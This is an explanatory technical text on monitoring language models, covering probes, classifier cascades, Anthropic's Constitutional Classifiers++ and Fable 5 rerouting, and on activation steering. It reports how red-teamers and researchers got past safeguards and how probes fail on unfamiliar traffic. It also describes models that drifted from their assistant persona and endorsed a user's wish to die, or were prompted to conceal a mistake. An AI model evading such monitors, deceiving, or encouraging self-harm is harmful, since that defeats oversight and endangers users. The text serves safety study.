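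No design was best on every measure. AlphaEvolve's probe missed fewer of the rewritten attacks than the selected probe but more of the known jailbreaks. When Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled their training runs, each of the two had the lower overall error about half the time. Another version of the rolling probe had a slightly lower error than either, at 2.50%, but its results varied more between runs.

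The paper says that this version outperforms all the language models tested, but in its main table the lowest error is that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was simply prompted to classify each request. The ranking depends on how the types of error are weighted. With an earlier set of weights, in which a missed attack counted 1 instead of 5, a rolling probe had the lowest error, at 0.87%, and the best language model had 0.94%. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so it can make sense to use a probe on every request and the language model only on doubtful cases.

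### Traffic unlike the training data

Real traffic can differ from the examples in more than prompt length. More generally, the probe may have learned something that happens to correlate with the label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections, depending on the model and the training set.

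To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When they reworded the prompts, the probes classified most of them correctly, so the phrasing had been causing many of the false alarms. Alarming words had a similar effect: the probes flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions containing words like "kill", such as how to kill a Python process.

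These probes were trained on only one source of harmful prompts, which makes failure more likely. Training on more sources helps but doesn't remove the problem. Fomin used 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on, and 0.912 on datasets that Fomin left out of training. Most datasets were either all harmful or all harmless, so a probe could often label a prompt correctly by detecting which dataset it came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. The hospital would have the same problem if it trained a probe on invented emergencies and real routine messages. It should train on both emergencies and routine messages from each source, and test the probe on a source not used in training.

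David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later repeated this kind of test with three models and nine datasets that contained harmful prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The AUROC on the omitted dataset was between 0.80 and 0.99, but at a threshold with 1% false positives, the probes caught between 2% and 78% of the harmful prompts. On one set of jailbreaks, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 8%. This can happen because AUROC counts every pair of harmful and harmless prompts equally, while the share caught at this threshold depends only on how many harmful prompts score higher than 99% of the harmless ones. When McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on unfamiliar data, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, and the best language model caught 55%.

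David and Fomin also found an improvement that takes little extra compute. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. They then discarded the instruction, so it had no effect on the model's answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of malicious messages caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 31% to 51%. With Qwen3.5-9B, it rose by less than five percentage points. Asking Llama to classify messages as "A" or "B" instead improved the AUROC almost as much, but lowered the share caught at 1% false positives. A similar instruction with the labels "emergency" and "routine" might help the hospital's probe, although David and Fomin did not test medical messages.

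### How many alarms are real

Consider a service that receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its probe has a false positive rate of 0.5% and misses 10% of the harmful requests, which is much better than most of the results above. The numbers of true and false alarms are

$$100 \times 0.9 = 90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.005 \approx 5{,}000$$

So only 90 of about 5,090 flagged requests are harmful, or 1.8%. At two minutes per request, a person would need about 170 hours to review them all. Blocking every flagged request would save that time but turn away about 5,000 legitimate ones.

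Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly change this, because even if the probe caught all 100, 98% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.05% helps much more, since it leaves 500 false alarms and about 15% of the alarms are then real. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's system, which combines probes with a larger classifier, flags 0.05% of real traffic in total.

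The same probe would work far better at the hospital, because emergencies are much more common than cyberattacks. Hazards made up 6% of the real patient messages that Basu and colleagues used. Out of 1,000 such messages, the probe would catch 54 emergencies, miss six and raise about five false alarms. The misses would then be the more serious problem, so the hospital could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

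### Information that the model may not use

A probe that reliably detects emergencies shows that a simple classifier can extract this information from the model's activations, which isn't enough to conclude that the model "knows" about the emergencies and that something stops it from saying so. The model computes its activations from the message, so much about the message can be recovered from them even if the later layers don't use it. Gao points out that the activations can't contain anything about an input that isn't already in the text. A good enough classifier could therefore find the same information by reading the message.

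The formula for the probe shows why the two can come apart. Logistic regression chooses $w$ because it separates the labelled examples, without regard to what the model does next. Suppose a later layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $M$. If someone adds a multiple of $w$ to $h$, the result is

$$M(h + \alpha w) = Mh + \alpha Mw$$

If $Mw$ is zero, the change has no effect on that product, however large $\alpha$ is. The model's answer might then stay the same even though the probe's score would change a lot. The direction might also track something that merely accompanies emergencies, such as an anxious tone.

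A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, as long as that direction continues to track emergencies. But someone who wants to correct the model's answers needs to know whether the model uses that direction. The high AUROC of Basu and colleagues' probe, for example, can't establish whether the model fails to use the information or uses it in some other way. To find out, one has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

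## Putting a monitor around the model

A monitor combines a detector, such as a probe, with software that acts on the detector's output. The operator has to decide which text the monitor checks, which kind of detector to use, and what happens after an alarm.

### What the monitor checks

A monitor on the *input* checks a message before the model answers it. This suits harmful requests, because the model never starts on an answer. It can't detect the hospital's fault, because the error is in the label, not the message. A monitor on the *output* alone can't detect it either, since "routine" is the right label for most messages. The hospital needs a monitor that checks the message and the label together.

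Anthropic had a similar problem with dangerous content. Its earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the answer classifier missed some harmful answers because it checked them without the question. They replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt first and then rechecks the whole conversation as the model writes.

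If the monitor checks an answer as the model writes it, the software can stop the answer partway, though the user may already have read the beginning. Repeated checks also give a harmless answer many chances to cause a false alarm, and a single alarm ends it. The alternative is to hold the answer back until the monitor has checked all of it. The delay would be annoying in a chatbot, but it hardly matters for a one-word triage label.

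If the model also uses files or web searches, the monitor should cover those too. Anthropic's monitors do, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text a user didn't type can therefore trigger an alarm.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a set of *rules*. The hospital's software could raise an alarm whenever a message contains "chest pain" and the model labels it routine. Staff can always find out why the alarm went off. But the rule would miss "a tight feeling across my chest", and it would flag a patient who mentions chest pain that went away last year.

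A *prompted model* is a second language model instructed to judge each exchange. It needs no training and handles unusual wording better, but Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the first could double the cost.

A *fine-tuned classifier* is a language model, usually a smaller one, that the operator has trained further just for monitoring. Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution, and has a model generate training examples from it. The operator still needs data and computing power, but much less than for retraining the main model, which stays frozen.

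A *probe* needs the least computation of the four that can learn from examples. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe using 4,096 numbers from each of a model's 46 layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### What happens after an alarm

The software can block the answer, have the model try again, pass the request to another model, or ask a person. The choice determines how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Suppose a share $r$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If acting on a harmful request brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a harmless one has a cost $C$, the monitor is worth having when

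$$r\,d\,B > (1-r)\,f\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{r\,d}{1-r}\cdot\frac{B}{C}$$

In the earlier example, 100 requests in a million were harmful and the probe caught 90% of them. If stopping one harmful answer is worth refusing 100 legitimate requests, the false positive rate must stay below 0.9%. If the software instead passes flagged requests to another model, and this bothers a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a refusal, the limit rises to 9%. Nobody knows $B$ this precisely, and a milder action may prevent less harm, but the tolerable rate clearly depends a lot on what happens to people flagged by mistake.

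*Blocking* is the harshest option for legitimate users. In the hospital, blocking alone would be dangerous, because a message with no label might wait even longer than one labelled routine.

*Retrying* takes little work, but it can let bad answers through. Suppose the model gives a bad answer every time, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. If the software allows five attempts, the chance that a bad answer gets through is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Retrying makes more sense if something changes between attempts, such as the prompt.

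*Asking a person* is limited by the reviewers' time. At two minutes per request, one reviewer can check 240 requests in an eight-hour day. If the million requests arrive in one day and 90 alarms are real, the reviewer has time for only 150 false ones, so the false positive rate has to stay below 0.015%. Review is much easier for the hospital, where the probe would flag about 59 of every 1,000 messages and a nurse could check those in two hours.

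*Passing the request to another model* is the option that Anthropic chose for Claude Fable 5, described below.

### Cascades

A *cascade* uses a cheap classifier for everything and a costlier one for the doubtful cases. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $s$ is the cheap classifier's score for a request, then

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{no alarm} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the costlier classifier} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{alarm} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

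The operator can also set $\tau_2$ so high that no score reaches it, and then only the costlier classifier can raise an alarm.

Take the service with a million requests again. Its probe flagged 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose all of these go to a language model that misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and assume that these rates still hold for the requests the probe passes on. The language model then raises

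$$90 \times 0.9 = 81 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$$

true and false alarms. About 62% of the alarms are now real, compared with 1.8% before, and reviewing them takes a little over four hours instead of 170. The price is that the cascade misses 19 harmful requests, where the probe alone missed 10.

The operator can catch some of these by lowering $\tau_1$. If the probe then missed only 2% of harmful requests but sent 5% of the harmless ones to the language model, the cascade would catch 88 harmful requests and raise 500 false alarms. The language model would also have ten times as many requests to check.

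The assumed error rates are probably too low. The harmless requests that a probe passes on to a language model are the ones that look like attacks, and these are hard for the language model to classify too. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short coding prompts but 14% of short, harmless security questions. At 14%, the 5,000 harmless requests would produce 700 false alarms instead of 50, and only about 10% of all alarms would be real. An operator should therefore measure the language model's error rates on requests that the probe has passed on.

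Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every request to Flash, then gradually let the probe decide the requests with the lowest and highest probe scores. At each step, they expanded the probe's share from whichever end of the score range added less error per Flash call avoided.

With about 8% of cases deferred to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% of cases would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every case to Flash, so the two figures probably come from different settings. The cascade plausibly improves on both parts because they make different mistakes. The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks, and Flash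 missed fewer of the rewritten attacks. Beyond a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse.

The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the published curves come from trying many thresholds on the test data. Kramár and colleagues don't consider this selection a problem because they varied only one parameter, but it could still make the cascade look slightly better than it is. Their monitor checks only inputs, so it would need further work to detect faults in the answers.

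### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, does check Claude's answers, to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team developed the system in steps and tested four versions.

They started with the separate classifiers for prompts and answers, then moved to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run. They then built a cascade in which a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. This reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4, though switching to the newer classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself. Because the small classifier processed every exchange, it made up about 77% of the remaining cost.

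So in the final version they replaced it with a linear probe on the activations of all layers. It is awkward to train a probe to score an unfinished answer, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that sentence as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

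On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It flagged more harmless scientific questions, however. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system computes

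$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each $z$ is a score before conversion to a probability. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, for example, the result is 0.75, so a confident probe can outweigh a classifier that leans the other way.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, so its verdicts did not affect users. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99% of what the probe flagged would have gone through. If every flag from the probe had led to a refusal, about one request in 18 would have been refused.

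To test how easily people could bypass each version, Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for *red-teaming*, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Participants found one such vulnerability in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming.

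| Version | Cost of the safeguard (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

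The final version uses about one fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system in 2025.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for the original system, a drop of 87%. But the rebuilt version of that system in the table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

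The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. If the final version were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be 1.75, and there would be an almost 50% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first version's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that the discoveries are independent, which may not be true. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and some of the questions between versions, and the versions protected different Claude models. The final version seems to need much less compute without being obviously weaker, but there is little evidence that it is stronger.

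Nobody in the bounty programme found a *universal* jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions, for the final version. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could defeat the safeguards. A configuration error can keep some traffic from reaching even a good classifier, so the hospital should test its monitor in the running system as well as on saved examples.

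### Rerouting requests in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that often reroute a request instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The cybersecurity monitor is again a cascade whose first stage is a probe. Using a weaker model makes sense here because the danger comes from abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

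Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers flag many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, they raised an alarm in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover far more topics. In line with the formula, Anthropic said it tolerated so many alarms because an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

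Diverting a task to another model can still leave the user with a worse result. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap of about five points is only a rough guide to how much rerouting lowers performance.

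API customers get a different default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and developers can then retry, send the request elsewhere or switch on automatic rerouting. This default seems sensible, since a developer's software may depend on knowing which model answered.

At launch, one set of Anthropic's safeguards, which concerned the development of advanced AI models, acted without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A legitimate user who gets a worse answer without being told can't report the false alarm or try another model, and the operator loses one of the few ways to learn about false alarms.

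The consequences can differ by topic. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks. It charges in the areas of biology, copying and AI development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity.

An operator can retrain a monitor while the model it protects stays frozen, and Anthropic did this twice within two months. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports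 that this reduced the rerouting of biology requests to another model by about 85% in tests. Many of the requests that were no longer rerouted were everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Professional research in areas such as virology still went to the other model.

The safeguards are hard but not impossible to break. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker completed 5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task but could not reliably complete one. Anthropic has kept rerouting in the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which can also fall back to Opus 4.8 on riskier cybersecurity requests.

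### When no better answer is available

The hospital would want to reroute in the other direction, from its small model to a stronger one. If the probe suggests a message is an emergency and the small model labels it "routine", the software could send that message to a larger model. This would be much cheaper than using the larger model for everything, provided the hospital can pay for it by the request. The hospital would also need to be allowed to send it patient data, and the larger model would have to be good at the messages the small one gets wrong, which the hospital could test on its collection of faulty cases.

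Without a better model or a nurse to take over, the monitor can only withhold the answer or, in triage with two labels, have the software change "routine" to "urgent". If the software changes the label, the probe is making the decision, with its own false positives, and the language model contributes little. Changing the label also doesn't correct any advice the model has written. If the model has advised the patient to rest at home, the software can only leave that advice unchanged or delete it and give the patient none. To get better advice from the same model, the hospital would have to change the computation that produces it.

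## Computing and applying a steering vector

Activation steering changes that computation by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The usual way to find the vector is the *difference of means*. The operator collects pairs of texts, one with the desired behaviour and one without, runs them through the frozen model and saves the activations at one layer, as for a probe. The steering vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

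$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For each token the model processes, the software replaces the activations $h$ at the chosen layer with $h + \alpha \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the group means were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0). Adding this direction at strength 2 moves the activation (0.5, 2) to (2.5, 2). The second number stays the same because its average is the same in both groups.

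Pairing matters because whatever the two texts share cancels out in the subtraction. If the hospital compared emergencies with routine messages, the vector would also contain every other difference between them, such as length or an anxious tone. The hospital could instead use each message twice, once with an instruction to look for danger signs and once without.

The method dates from 2023. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how *activation addition* used a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to change the sentiment or topic of a model's text. *Contrastive activation addition* later used many pairs to control traits such as flattery. Also in 2023, *inference-time intervention* steered selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and *representation engineering* applied similar methods to a range of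 safety-related behaviours.

### Choosing the texts, tokens, layer and strength

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that steering vectors often work badly when they are computed from the activations of texts that show the desired behaviour. They steered three models towards 20 targets, such as using many emojis, mentioning dogs or refusing requests. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The table gives average success rates for vectors from different sources.

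| Text that supplied the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. Their best source for all three models combined an instruction, a few examples and an unfinished answer. For dogs, one such answer stopped at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The hospital might therefore record activations at the last token before the label. All these rates are for the best layer and strength found in each case, so an operator who must fix the settings in advance should expect lower rates. The ranking also doesn't always hold. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better than using the last token of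 the prompt.

There is no formula for choosing the layer and strength, so the operator has to try several combinations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to conceal a mistake, then tried to make it honest by steering. In a second experiment, the prompt made the model dismissive towards upset users, and they steered it towards compassion. They tested all 80 layers at several strengths, ruled out settings that made the text less than 90% as coherent as normal, and kept the one that scored highest for honesty or compassion. Steering at very early or very late layers had little effect. The best layer was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion.

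Papers scale their vectors differently, so a strength from one can't be reused in another. Herbster and colleagues defined a strength of 1 as the whole distance between the two group means, and their best strengths for constant steering were 4 and 2. In the two-dimensional example, those strengths would be moves of 8 and 4, far beyond the mean of the positive group.

Constant steering raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100 when applied to every token, including the prompt, but only to 38 when applied to just the generated tokens. With an honest prompt and no steering, the score was 93. Part of the gap between 75 and 38 may be specific to this experiment, because the dishonesty came from an instruction in the prompt, and steering the prompt tokens can weaken that instruction directly. The hospital's model has no such instruction.

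### Other ways to find a direction

The operator finds a *learned vector* by optimisation, adjusting it step by step until the steered model produces the desired answers, much as with a learned prefix. This needs gradients and a separate round of training for each behaviour. Some methods instead train a second network that produces a vector for any requested concept. In tests reported in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), one such network more than tripled the time needed to process the prompt but added nothing to the time per generated token.

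A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from one. The operator looks for a feature that matches the behaviour and adds a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that single features could shift a model between its usual assistant character and a role-played one, even though most of these features were barely active when the model spoke as the assistant. So an operator can't dismiss a feature because it is barely active in ordinary use. The main obstacle is that the method needs an autoencoder already trained for the model, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that only a few model families have one.

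Feng and colleagues steer individual numbers within the activations. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Steering all 128 numbers in one attention head raised this to 73.7%, and steering only one of them raised it to 74.5%. They argue that a whole vector mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. But the single number was the best of the 32 they tried in that head, so luck may explain some of its advantage. Their full method selects up to 100 numbers and changes each in proportion to its current value, so the size of the change depends on the input.

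### Three policies for applying the vector

The simplest policy is to steer every request. If two messages have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, steering adds $\alpha \hat v$ to both, so the difference between them stays the same. If the rest of the model only compared the activations with a cut-off, steering towards "urgent" would be equivalent to lowering that cut-off. The later layers are more complicated than that, but the hospital should check whether steering also causes more false alarms.

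*Conditional steering* adds the vector only when a classifier raises an alarm. If $s$ is the classifier's score and $\tau$ its threshold, then

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha \hat v & \text{if } s > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Capping* sets a floor $c$ for the projection $\hat v \cdot h$, which measures how far the activations extend along the direction. It adds just enough of the unit direction to reach the floor:

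$$h' = h + \max(0,\; c - \hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

The activation (0.5, 2) has a projection of 0.5, so with a floor of 2, the rule adds 1.5 to the first number and gives (2, 2). The activation (3, 1) doesn't change because its projection is already above the floor. The next table compares the three policies, assuming the classifier raises an alarm whenever the first number is below 2.

| Activation | Always on, strength 2 | Conditional, strength 2 | Capped, floor 2 |
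|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1.9, 1) | (3.9, 1) | (3.9, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Constant steering moves (3, 1) even though it needs no correction. Conditional steering leaves (3, 1) unchanged but moves (1.9, 1) well past it. Capping makes the smallest change that reaches the floor.

Capping makes sense only for a property that should always be present, such as honesty. Most messages to the hospital are not emergencies, so a floor on an "emergency" direction would make routine messages look urgent. Conditional steering, with the probe as the classifier, fits triage better. The probe would still make the decision, as it does when software changes the label, but the model might also write advice that fits the new label.

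### Conditional steering in practice

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a method that uses two vectors. A *behaviour vector* makes the model refuse. To compute it, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical beginnings of refusals or agreements. A *condition vector* indicates when to refuse. They computed it from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. They took the direction along which the combined examples varied most, instead of subtracting means.

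When a prompt arrives, the software measures how closely the activations at an early layer align with the condition vector. If the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold, the software adds the behaviour vector at later layers throughout the answer. An automatic search finds the layer, the threshold and which side counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search gave layer 7, with a similarity below 0.048 counting as harmful. Hermes then refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Constant steering with the same kind of vector made models refuse harmless prompts as well.

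The low rate of wrong refusals may not hold in real use. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts and included requests like naming two countries that use the euro, rather than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An operator may also not need steering for refusals, since a monitor with the same classifier could block the request and return a standard message. Conditional steering is more useful when the right answer depends on the request and nobody can write it in advance.

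Later methods vary the condition. *GAPS* (2026) describes one method that scales the steering strength by a probe's output instead of switching steering on or off. *GAPS* itself applies the condition separately to each generated token and each number in the activations. *Steering Without Side Effects*, by Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, also steers only suspicious requests, but it can't be used on a frozen model because it first trains the model to behave normally on harmless requests even when steered.

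Herbster and colleagues use logistic regression to find a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, then check every token against it. Their *target rule* moves any activation below the boundary to a fixed projection. Their *mirror rule* reflects it across the boundary, so activations further below move further. If the first coordinate is the projection, the boundary is 2 and the target is 3, the target rule would move (1.9, 1) to (3, 1), while a simple reflection would move it only to (2.1, 1). They compared both rules with constant steering and measured general ability on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

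| Policy | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Always on | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target rule | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The mirror rule did the least damage but corrected less. The target rule did more damage than constant steering in the honesty test, because tokens in ordinary exam questions often fell below the honesty boundary and the rule treated them as dishonest. The selected target was also 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. That figure looks larger because whole-answer averages vary less than single tokens, but tokens moved by mistake still ended up far from normal. An operator who uses any such threshold should therefore check where unrelated text falls relative to it.

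### Capping along the Assistant Axis

In a January 2026 study, Lu and colleagues used capping against what they call *persona drift*. Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful assistant, but in some conversations a model slips into another character and may encourage delusions or self-harm. They looked for a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character.

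The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they wrote five system prompts and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer played the role. They discarded roles with too few successful answers and averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its normal character.

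The roles varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like consultant and reviewer, with the normal assistant close to the second end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* at each layer as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. This axis pointed in a similar direction to the main line of variation. They recommend using the difference of means because the main line of variation doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others.

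In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The axis measures departure from the usual character, not harm. For example, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

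To set the floor, the researchers measured the projections of the answers they had collected and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The paper places this floor at about the average projection of the normal assistant. If the assistant's projections are spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary answers fall below the floor, so capping probably changes many of them slightly. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, instead presents capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

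Capping one layer had no useful effect. The paper doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that later layers keep adding to the residual stream. If capping gives (2, 2) and the next layer adds (−1, 0), the projection falls to 1 again, and only another cap will restore it. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). The researchers did not report capping results for Gemma.

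They tested each setting on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, and measured ability with four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best setting cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the benchmark scores, and a few scores rose slightly. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

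These are relative reductions. Without steering, the jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26–35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the best of many settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it would on new ones.

They then replayed a few long conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user in distress said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped Llama endorsed this. The capped model identified the signs of a crisis and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages stayed fixed, so we can't tell from the replay how a person would have responded to the better answers. The axis also came from English prompts, so a cap would need separate testing in other languages.

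For the hospital, capping along this axis might keep a patient-facing chatbot in character. It probably wouldn't help with triage, because a model can behave like an assistant and still miss an emergency.

### Running steering in a serving system

Applying a steering vector takes almost no computation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates that adding a vector in Llama-2-7B increases computation by about 0.00003%. A 100-token steering prompt placed before a 20-token request adds 84% to prompt processing, but only 0.4% to the computation for each generated token. Methods that need another network add more overhead. For a vision-language model, *Dr. No* (2026) measured 1% more running time and 0.5 GiB more memory with a sparse autoencoder and a gate.

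In practice, the activations are hard to access. Programs such as vLLM gain speed partly by fixing the sequence of operations on the graphics processor in advance, as a *CUDA graph*. Ordinary research code interrupts the model between layers, which doesn't work with a fixed sequence. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues builds the steering step into the sequence, and they report only a small slowdown during generation.

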